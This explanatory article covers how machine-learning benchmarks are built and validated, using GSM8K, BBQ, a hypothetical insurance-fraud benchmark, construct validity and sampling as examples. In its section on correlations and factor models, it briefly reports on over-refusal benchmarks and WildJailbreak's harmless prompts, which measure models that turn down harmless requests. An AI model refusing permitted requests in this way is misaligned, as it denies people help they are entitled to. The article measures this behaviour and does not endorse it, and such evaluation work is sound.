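# How to build a machine-learning benchmark: problem definition, dataset and metrics, and the case for shared standards

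## The parts of a benchmark and how they fit together

A machine-learning benchmark consists of a fixed problem, a set of test cases and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The systems can be anything that learns from data, such as a program that reads handwriting, a weather model, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that answers exam questions. Each system works on the same cases and gets a numerical score under the same rule. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of those scores.

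Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add the condition that a community of researchers must adopt a dataset and metric as its shared way of comparing methods before they count as a benchmark. Builders don't fully control whether this happens. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how adoption tends to happen. One team picks a dataset, perhaps because it is at hand, and if the team's paper does well, everyone who wants to beat it has to use the same dataset.

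People use benchmarks to choose between systems, to track a field's progress over the years, and to back claims about what a system can do. Backing a claim about ability takes much more than choosing between two systems, which only requires ranking them correctly, and rankings can be fairly stable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how a team followed the original recipe to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark central to computer vision in the 2010s. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The exact scores therefore depended partly on the particular pictures in the test set, but the ranking did not. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt warns that rankings are less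 stable for language models, since adding weak models to a popular many-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

### Where the format came from

In the early 1960s, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters, but only their inventors had tested them. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then used the cards to test a rival method by Bledsoe and Browning. Its inventors had recorded an accuracy of 78.4%, but Orr and Kang report that it scored 19.6% on the cards. Highleyman later mailed the data to anyone who would pay for copying and shipping. Bledsoe tried again on these characters, training his method on 40 of the writers and testing it on the other ten. This is probably the earliest documented split between training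 and test data.

A funding problem turned this habit into an institution. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had attacked machine translation in a 1966 committee report and speech recognition in a 1969 letter, which called a typical project "an experience, not an experiment". Most American research in both fields stopped. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US military's research agency, he had to persuade sceptics that this time would be different. The solution, as Liberman describes it in the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, was to give all participating groups the same material for training and testing, and to have a program score their results with a metric fixed in advance. Jelinek's group at IBM already worked this way.

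The common task framework needs public training data, competitors who sign up for the same task, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they have not seen. One early product of the framework was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) counts it among the oldest benchmark datasets in speech recognition.

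Many researchers grumbled that the constant testing was like being back in kindergarten. But the framework let newcomers join cheaply, and it gave funders proof of slow, steady progress in years without a breakthrough. It also suited the problems of the time. DARPA wanted speech transcribed, and the test was to transcribe speech, so there was little dispute that a higher score meant progress. Raji and colleagues think the trouble began when researchers kept the format but replaced the practical problem with something like "general language understanding", which they argue no dataset can contain.

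### From phenomenon to score

Once the thing of interest and the thing on the test come apart, a series of steps has to connect them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, break a benchmark into phenomenon, task, metric and claim. Splitting some of those further gives this chain:

- The phenomenon is the ability or property that the builders want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning.
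- The task is the concrete problem a system gets, with its inputs, the resources it may use and the output it must produce.
- An item is one test case: a single question, image or record. The items stand in for a target population, the whole set of cases about which the score should be informative.
- The ground truth is whatever decides if an output is right. It can be a set of labels, an answer key or a checking program.
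- The metric is the formula that turns scored outputs into a number.
- Aggregation is the rule that combines several numbers into one, across items, classes or tasks.
- The claim is the sentence people then want to write, for example that one model reasons better than another.

Alongside the chain runs the protocol, meaning everything that stays fixed while systems take the test: prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing time.

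For a great many benchmarks the middle of the chain fits into one line:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $x_i$ the input of item $i$, $y_i$ its ground truth, $n$ the number of items and $s$ the scoring rule. In the simplest case, $s$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of items the system got right. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same average with an error measure in place of $s$, and they give conditions under which it is a good estimate of how the system would do on new cases. The test data must be independent of the system, which means, for example, that nobody trained it on them. The items must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

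The formula leaves out the phenomenon and the claim, and it includes the task only as the inputs and answers that somebody collected. It also leaves out the target population, so the score is calculated the same way whether the $n$ items are a careful sample or the first thousand somebody found. An item with a wrong $y_i$ counts as much as an item with a right one. Much of the protocol is implicit in $f$, because a model with a calculator and a hundred attempts is in effect a different $f$ from the same model without them.

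*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025), from a working group of the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, gives a fuller specification. It defines a benchmark by its infrastructure, dataset, task, metrics, constraints, results and version. This covers most of the protocol, including the hardware, but has no component for the claim.

### GSM8K, link by link

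GSM8K is a short example of how these parts fit together. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Bean and colleagues take the phenomenon to be multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to read a short problem and work out a number. Contractors wrote the items, sometimes starting from suggestions generated by the language model GPT-3. Each item takes two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic. To check the ground truth, the team had other workers solve every problem again, and fixed or removed those where the answers differed. In a further check of a subset, answers still differed on 1.7% of the problems.

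One problem asks how much food a kennel needs in a week if it has three German shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms each per day, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. The ground truth is 147. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) answered 49, and one with 175 billion answered 56. The larger model's answer is partly right, since 56 is the weekly total for one dog of each breed, but under exact match both answers get 0. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and those get 1. This is a real gap between the metric and the phenomenon when the phenomenon is reasoning, though a rule that is consistent and easy to apply may be worth it. Aggregation is the mean over the test problems.

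A model's GSM8K score is not well defined until the protocol is specified, because the protocol can change the score greatly. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. The team also had a model produce 100 solutions per problem and a second model, the verifier, pick the best one. With the full training set, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

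GSM8K is no longer a useful test of current models. In 2021 its creators estimated, in what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model trained on the problems in the ordinary way would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that the leading models of early 2025 scored about 95%. By then, some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores.

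When scores are that high, errors in the benchmark start to matter more than differences between models. Vendrow and colleagues drew 300 GSM8K problems at random, discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. One of the discarded problems starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The 27 faulty problems are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. There may be more, because they only inspected problems that at least one model had got wrong. Their standard was probably stricter than that of the 2021 check, which looked only for disagreement between workers. Still, a lead of one or two points near the top of GSM8K is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

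### A benchmark for insurance fraud

Suppose an insurer wants a benchmark for models that flag fraudulent claims. It has 100,000 past claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent. The phenomenon to be measured is the ability to recognise fraud. The task could be to read one claim file and answer "fraud" or "honest". The items are the past claims, the target population is future claims, and the ground truth is the insurer's record of which claims were fraudulent.

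Even here, every link is a decision that can be wrong. The file of an old claim may contain letters and notes written after the claim came in, and a model that uses them has an easier job than the real one. Fraudsters change their methods, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. If investigators only looked into claims that seemed odd, frauds that nobody suspected appear in the records as honest claims. And the plain average gives each claim the same weight, so frauds make up only one hundredth of the score, even though they are the reason for building the benchmark.

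### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the phenomenon people say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, which often tries to measure things nobody can check directly, such as personality. Construct validity has several kinds, which are easiest to tell apart in a concrete case like the fraud benchmark.

Face validity only means that the test looks right to someone who knows the subject, and an experienced claims handler could judge it in an afternoon. Content validity means that the items cover the whole phenomenon rather than "only an easily measurable subset" (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). A benchmark of only car accidents would lack content validity for an insurer that also covers houses. Criterion validity means that the scores agree with an outside measure of the same thing. It is usually called predictive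 validity when that measure is taken later, and the insurer could check it by seeing whether the models with the best scores go on to catch the most fraud.

Ecological validity is how closely the test matches the conditions of real use, including half-completed forms. Convergent validity means that scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that they don't simply follow scores on a test of something else, such as reading bad scans. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, also lists the consequences of using the score, which for fraud would include what happens to honest customers who are flagged as fraudulent.

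*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names two ways a benchmark can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test covers only part of the phenomenon it is meant to measure. GSM8K needs no concepts beyond early algebra, so it badly underrepresents mathematical reasoning in general. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the phenomenon affects the score. OpenAI's 2021 models often got simple sums wrong, and the team gave them a calculator, which removed some of the effect of arithmetic errors on a test of reasoning. The calculator would have made the benchmark useless if it had been meant to test arithmetic.

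This is why calling a benchmark valid or invalid is a little misleading without saying for what. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, and each wider conclusion has additional conditions. A high GSM8K score was decent evidence that a model could solve most problems of that sort. Concluding that it would do as well on other sets of word problems requires knowing that its performance holds up across related datasets. Concluding that it can reason mathematically also requires an argument that word problems capture the essentials of mathematical reasoning, which more benchmark scores can't supply by themselves. A decision to deploy a model adds further conditions, including that the score reflects actual usefulness and that the model is fair to different groups of people.

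Bowman and Dahl concede, in a passage that Raji and colleagues quote, that no simple test settles any of this. But we can still identify where a disagreement lies. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) separates disputes over whether a definition captures what people mean by a word like "reasoning" from disputes over whether the test matches the definition. Disputes about the test are hard to resolve until someone has written the definition down.

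## Turning an aim into a task definition

"Recognise insurance fraud" is an aim, but it is too vague to build a test from. Two teams could accept it, yet collect different insurance claims, label them by different rules and disagree about which model is better. To turn the aim into a task definition, the builders have to name the phenomenon, set its scope, split it into sub-abilities, choose a task that requires it, specify what a system receives and returns, and state what counts as success.

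### The steps for the fraud benchmark

The name should be a description specific enough to dispute. "Telling from a claim file whether the claimant lied on purpose" is better than "fraud detection" because it excludes honest mistakes, like a wrong date. For words with no agreed meaning, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what does not count, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. The insurer could add that recognising the name of a customer it has caught before is not fraud detection.

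The next step is to set the benchmark's scope. It might cover car and home claims from private customers in one country, and leave out fraud by garages or by the insurer's own staff. Each exclusion limits the conclusions that a good score can support, so users need to know about it.

To catch a lie, a model may have to notice that two documents contradict each other, know what a repair usually costs, or see that a photo shows a different car. A single score would hide the fact that a model can be good at one of these sub-abilities and poor at the others. GSM8K has this problem on a small scale. Its creators attribute the difficulty of its questions to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would have liked to know how much each one matters.

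The task should be hard to do well without the phenomenon. A quiz about the warning signs of fraud would be easy to write, but a model could pass it with textbook knowledge. A closer match is deciding which new claims to send to an investigator, as claims handlers do every day. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) sets a similar standard for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer jobs for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps): a professional should recognise each task as part of their job.

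Then the builders specify the inputs, resources and outputs. The system gets the file as it stood on the day the claim arrived, which excludes later letters. It may use a price list for repairs but not the web, where it might find a report of the trial. It answers "fraud" or "honest" and succeeds if the answer matches what the insurer finally established.

Bercovich has a rough test of whether a description like this is complete. Two experts read it, and each writes a program to check the answers. If the description is complete, anyone who passes one program would also pass the other. The instruction "flag the fraudulent claims" fails this test because the two experts may define "fraudulent" differently.

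### Two definitions of "fraudulent"

Suppose that 400 of the insurer's 1,000 fraudulent claims are for losses that never happened, such as staged crashes. The other 600 are for real losses with an inflated bill. On a narrow definition, only an invented loss is fraud. On a broad one, any deliberate lie that raises the payment is fraud. Both are reasonable, and the same 100,000 files then give two benchmarks, one with 0.4% fraud and one with 1%. Here are two invented models:

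| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented losses caught, out of 400 | 360 | 200 |
| Inflated bills caught, out of 600 | 60 | 480 |
| Share of fraud caught, narrow definition | 90% | 50% |
| Share of fraud caught, broad definition | 42% | 68% |

Model A scores higher than model B on the narrow benchmark and lower on the broad one, although neither benchmark contains a mistake. The narrow benchmark counts the 480 inflated bills that B flags as false alarms. The insurer loses money to both staged crashes and inflated bills, so it would probably choose the broad definition, which keeps the share of fraud at 1%. A police unit that hunts for staged crashes might choose the narrow one.

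*The Benchmark Trap (2026)* treats it as normal for people to understand the same word differently for different purposes. If two benchmarks have "fraud" in their names, readers may compare their scores even if they define it differently. This is an example of what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, treating two different things as the same because they share a name. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen applies the term to words like "reasoning" and "common sense".

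### How 445 benchmarks handled it

Bean and colleagues' November 2025 review is the broadest evidence on how builders make these decisions. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced them to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those. When the team checked the model's screening on 50 articles, it had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review.

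Each article had one main reviewer, who filled in a codebook, a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer translated the answers into standard categories, and the main reviewer checked the result. To measure consistency, two people also coded each of 46 randomly chosen articles independently. The team reported their agreement as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

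where $P_o$ is the share of articles on which the two reviewers agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means as much as they would reach by picking answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.52, but it varied widely:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Agreement ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|
| Defines its phenomenon | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested (where there is one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
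| Phenomenon consists of several sub-abilities | 61.2% | 0.38 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.15 |
| Chooses items at least partly by convenience | 39.3% | 0.12 |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% | 0.51 |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Offers evidence of its own validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | none given |

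The finding that 78% of articles define their phenomenon is the least reliable figure. The two reviewers agreed on whether there was an explicit definition in only 54% of articles. If each had said yes to a random 78% of the articles, they would have agreed on about 66%. The finding therefore shows only that most articles seem to define their phenomenon, and the reviewers' question was hard to answer consistently. Whether contested definitions outnumber agreed ones depends on which articles are counted. Among articles that offer a definition, slightly more definitions are agreed than contested. Across all articles, the appendix counts 225 contested phenomena, 203 agreed ones and 27 without a definition.

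Constructed tasks, such as questions about an invented conversation, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks and were the only kind of task in 28.5%. For sampling, 55.2% deliberately picked items from across a defined range, 46.2% filtered a larger set by rules, and only 17.1% drew items at random. Many combined methods. Besides exact match, 20.9% gave partial credit, 17.1% had a language model judge the answers, and 13.0% used human ratings.

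The paper also reports that 31.2% of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. According to the appendix, however, only 23 articles made such a comparison, and for another 119 the reviewers noted that the benchmark was already realistic. The paper omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, some of which are influential.

A benchmark can work even if its paper doesn't defend its validity. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, although its creators did no error analysis. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes from the lack of validity evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless, which goes further than the review, since the review counts what the articles report. Hardt, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine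 learning", and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws. But if nobody has checked the link between the task and the phenomenon, users can't tell whether a benchmark works. The link can fail in two main ways.

### When a system can skip the phenomenon

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the hypothesis "Nobody is making music" contradicts the premise "A man is playing the guitar on a stage". Seeing the contradiction should require both sentences.

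In 2018, Tsuchiya and, separately, Gururangan and colleagues found that the hypotheses contained cues to the right label, so a model could do well without reading the premise. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, places these studies in a longer line of work on such shortcuts. The cues can arise unintentionally: if the people who write the hypotheses tend to use "nobody" or "not" when writing contradictions, those words reveal the label.

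A partial-input baseline reveals this. Researchers remove a part of each item that the task is supposed to need, train a system on what is left, and compare its score with guessing. If the system does much better than guessing, the task doesn't require what its definition says it requires. In the fraud benchmark, suppose investigators scan every file they open, so most frauds enter the dataset as scans and most honest claims as ordinary documents. A model given only the file type would catch most of the fraud, and the insurer would have to convert everything to one format.

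A low score from a partial-input baseline rules out only the shortcut it tests, while a high score proves that a shortcut exists but not that a particular model uses it. To find out whether a model does, researchers build challenge sets from items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues did this for language inference in 2019 and found that BERT and its relatives, the leading language models of the time, relied on surface cues. Benchmark builders also have to be sure that the part of the input left out of the baseline is really essential to the task. The size of an insurance claim, for example, may legitimately predict fraud, and a good score from that alone wouldn't be a defect.

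### When the task demands something extra

A model can also have the ability being tested and still fail because the task requires something else. Output formats are a common cause, and 21.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review require a structured data format such as JSON. Bercovich gives the example of an agent that calculates an amount correctly but is marked wrong for putting a dollar sign before it.

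Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, including bAbI, a collection of simple reading puzzles. The bAbI instructions were to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions and answered "west" was marked wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on those 52 items.

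The team dropped bAbI and three other benchmarks because their rankings seemed to reflect how well models followed a format. The team's rankings on these four had an average correlation of only 0.25 with HELM's, an earlier large-scale study that showed models some worked examples first. On ten other benchmarks, the correlation was 0.74. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these numbers are rough, but the raw outputs support the decision. On one of the four, Llama-2-70B never gave an answer the scoring program could use.

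Missing information is another kind of extra demand. Bercovich describes task authors who start with instructions that work and delete words until the models fail. The resulting task is hard mainly because models must guess what the author had in mind. Authors can avoid this by stating in advance what should make the task hard, then reading the logs of failed attempts to check whether that caused the failures. Format requirements are easier to deal with. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow the format separately and allowing retries.

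### BBQ: a bias test that tracks reasoning

The most important example in Desai and colleagues' paper is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and the correct answer, "not answerable". A model may choose John because it has a bias about men and women, or simply because it reasons badly.

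To see which of these matters more, the team compared how BBQ accuracy ranks the models with how other benchmarks rank them. They used the Spearman correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For a benchmark $b$ they calculated

$$T(b) = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in \text{reasoning}} |\rho(b,j)| \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{j \in \text{bias}} |\rho(b,j)|$$

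A positive value means that $b$ has more in common with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. For BBQ accuracy, the value was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reached a similar result by another method. It analyzed 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, and found that BBQ aligned much more strongly with general reasoning than with safety.

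BBQ also has a separate bias score for this problem, which takes the direction of a model's errors into account. Some BBQ items include the facts needed to answer the question, and *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains that low accuracy on those items needn't indicate bias, because the wrong answers may not follow the stereotype. But people usually report accuracy, and Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A company that improves its model's reasoning can therefore expect the model to look less biased, even if its bias hasn't changed.

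The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy alone can't support a claim about bias, but weaker evidence that it measures only reasoning. The bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another, so almost any of them would look like a poor fit for the group, and the gap of 0.15 is modest.

### Correlations and factor models

The same approach can check a whole family of benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske proposed the basic design in psychology in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, to see whether tests agree because they measure the same trait or only because they use the same method.

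Desai and colleagues adapted this to the 48 benchmarks that remained after they also removed four saturated ones. Safety benchmarks often did poorly on the convergent part. Rankings on two tests of bias, or on two tests of refusing harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed well with one another but did poorly on the discriminant part, because reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

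Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, which refusal benchmarks can't measure. Models that scored high on refusal benchmarks tended to score low on over-refusal benchmarks, so the second test added information, as its designers intended.

These patterns are inconclusive on their own. Weak agreement between two bias tests may mean that one is bad, or that their builders had different but equally sensible ideas of bias. Strong agreement between reasoning and knowledge tests doesn't show that they measure the same thing, because large models tend to be better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general effect before comparing the benchmarks.

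Factor models go down to individual items. They assume that a few hidden abilities explain the pattern of right and wrong answers, and estimate those abilities from the data. In the version that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) sets out, the probability that model $m$ gets item $j$ right is

$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma(a_j^\top \theta_m + d_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is a list of the model's abilities, $a_j$ measures how much the item depends on each of them, and $d_j$ makes the item easier or harder. $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If a benchmark measures the ability in its definition, its items should depend mainly on that ability.

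Ai2 fitted a model of this kind without specifying which ability each benchmark was meant to measure, and found two abilities, which the team identified as safety and general reasoning. In WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, the harmful prompts aligned with safety, but the harmless prompts, which test for excessive refusal, aligned more with general reasoning. The builders could fix this by scoring the two kinds of prompt separately.

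Researchers name such factors by looking at the items in each group and deciding what they have in common. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that factors found this way are products of the analysis and can't be refuted by the data. Its alternative is a confirmatory model, where researchers specify in advance which items should depend on which ability. The data can then count against the model by fitting it badly. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the specification came from the benchmark's designers.

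In Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), the main factor in an ordinary factor model appears to be mostly a stand-in for model size, measured by the number of parameters. When Kearns, who also co-wrote the 445-benchmark review, let size influence the abilities explicitly, this factor disappeared and the fit improved. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that two such checks, tests of structure and tests of prediction, give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

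The easiest first check on a new benchmark is probably to see which existing benchmarks rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues released all their models' answers, so a builder can run some of the same models on the new items and correlate the results. If the insurer's benchmark ranked models almost exactly as a scan-reading test does, that would be a warning that it may mostly measure scan reading.

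### The argument against "general" benchmarks

All of these checks need a definition that excludes something. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability lack one, and that better data can't make up for it. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

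Raji and colleagues argue that a general ability is supposed to hold across contexts, but a dataset is always a finite set of cases that particular people collected in a particular context. For those cases to represent the rest, the builders would need a principle for choosing them, such as a theory of which skills make up language understanding. Raji and colleagues find that in practice teams had no such principle and collected what they had at hand.

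One of their examples is ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, described as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". Another is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its creators presented as an evaluation of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues object to treating a high score on these benchmarks as progress towards vision or language understanding in general, though they don't deny that the benchmarks are useful.

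The linguist David Schlangen notes that a task can be defined both by a description in words and by a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs. Machine-learning researchers tend to rely on the dataset. But if the dataset is the only definition of "language understanding", nobody can show that it misses something, because there is nothing to compare it with.

The best reply is that a general ability can be estimated from many benchmarks, even though no single one can capture it. Psychologists infer personality traits from patterns across many imperfect tests, and Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, recommends the same approach for AI. Kearns argues that although each of the many mathematical benchmarks has its own faults, by the law of large numbers their combined results should give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them.

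Averaging across benchmarks removes only independent errors. If most benchmarks use similar formats or reuse each other's questions, they share their errors, and adding more of them won't remove those errors. The effect of scoring format in Desai and colleagues' data is an error of this kind. The comparison with psychology also has a weakness. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists calibrated their tests on people, so we can't assume the same tests measure the same traits in a language model.

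Prediction is a stronger basis for the reply. If abilities estimated from one set of tests predict the results on tests that were left out, the estimates are informative beyond the original items. Kearns's model did this better than the existing method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. But the tests he left out came from the same collection as the rest, BIG-Bench Hard, so the predictions reached only a fairly short way beyond the original items. The reply seems sound for an ability with stated limits, such as solving school mathematics problems in various formats. It does not yet work for "general" ability without limits, because nobody can say which tests would be a fair sample.

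People often make the wider claim anyway. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell policymakers to check exactly what someone is claiming, what the test covered, and whether the two match. As an example, they say people often use GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning. The fraud benchmark would support the statement "Model B caught 68% of the known fraud in this insurer's past car and home claims", but not "Model B can detect fraud".

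## Choosing items that represent the target population

Model B scored 68% on one insurer's past claims, but the insurer wants to know how the model will perform on future ones. Whether it will score similarly on those depends largely on representativeness, or how closely the items match the target population in kind and proportion.

### Drawing a sample

The builders first describe the target population precisely enough that anyone could tell whether a case belongs to it. For the fraud benchmark, the population could be all car and home claims that private customers in one country will file with this insurer next year.

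Next, the benchmark's builders need a sampling frame, a list of cases to draw from. Nobody has a list of next year's claims, so the insurer has to use its 100,000 past claims and consider what is missing from them. For example, the list may not include claims that customers withdrew after the first phone call, and some of those were probably fraudulent. When there is no list of existing cases to use, as with mathematical word problems, builders can list the kinds of problem and write items for each.

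Fixing the list of candidate items before drawing from it is good practice. To check its automatic judges, *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, froze a list of 1,440 scored outputs and then drew 240, with equal numbers from each level of difficulty.

Suppose the insurer can afford to prepare 2,000 claims. It has four main ways to choose them:

- Simple random sampling gives every claim the same chance. The sample would contain about 20 frauds, which is a fair picture of the whole but too few to show much about fraud.
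- Stratified sampling divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. The insurer could take 500 of the 1,000 frauds and 1,500 of the 99,000 honest claims. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends choosing the groups with a domain expert, by features that may affect how the model behaves, such as region or type of transaction.
- Targeted sampling means picking cases deliberately to cover a range. An investigator could choose 20 examples of each of ten known schemes. Every scheme is then in the test, but the score doesn't reflect how common each one is.
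- Convenience sampling takes what is at hand, such as claims that went to court, because lawyers have already put those files in order. They are probably the frauds that were easiest to prove.

In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of the benchmarks used only convenience sampling. One example they give is reusing questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. In an older case, the TIMIT speech recordings, Barocas and colleagues report that most of the speakers worked for one company, Texas Instruments. Of the 630 speakers, 578 were White and 70% were men, and early speech recognition worked worse for some groups than for others.

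### Correcting for oversampling

A quarter of the stratified sample is fraud, compared with 1% of all claims, so a plain average over it would be misleading. The correction is to weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply this standard tool of survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, to AI benchmarks:

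$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases on the list, $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is the score on item $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that item $i$ entered the sample. Each fraud had a 1 in 2 chance of being sampled, so it counts for 2 claims, while each honest claim had a 1 in 66 chance and counts for 66.

Suppose a model is right about 340 of the 500 frauds and 1,470 of the 1,500 honest claims. Its unweighted accuracy is 1,810 out of 2,000, or 90.5%. With weights, it is

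$$\frac{340 \times 2 + 1{,}470 \times 66}{100{,}000} = 97.7\%$$

This is the best estimate of its accuracy on the full list, though accuracy may be the wrong metric when fraud is this rare. The insurer can separately report the 68% accuracy on frauds, which is now based on 500 cases instead of about 20.

Weighting works only if the builders know each item's chance of selection and every case on the list had some chance of being selected. Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they got from a language model. Responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be drawn, but the analysis ignored this and treated the samples as random. The estimates of satisfaction were wrong, and larger samples didn't help. The 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, because a larger sample narrows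 the interval around the wrong number. Similarly, ten thousand court cases would be no better a guide to ordinary claims than a thousand.

Random sampling is also hard to beat for shortening an existing benchmark. Several methods use the results of earlier models to pick the most informative questions. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which none of these methods consistently did better than random sampling when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones.

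### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

Builders can also check how much of a target population existing benchmarks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with all paid work in the United States.

The team used O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations, as their list of that work. They arranged it by domain and by skill. The domain arrangement divides 23 job families, such as legal work, into occupations and their tasks. The skill arrangement starts with four broad kinds of activity and ends with 41 detailed ones, such as getting information. The team added employment and salary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical.

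GPT-5 then read each benchmark task and named all the domains and skills it involved. Coverage is the share of categories that at least one task reaches:

$$c(\mathcal{E}, T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|\mathcal{P}(T)|}$$

In this formula, $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of categories that the tasks $\mathcal{E}$ cover, and $\mathcal{P}(T)$ is the set of all categories in the arrangement $T$. To save money, the team mapped only 10,288 of the tasks, sampling the larger benchmarks in batches until further batches added little coverage.

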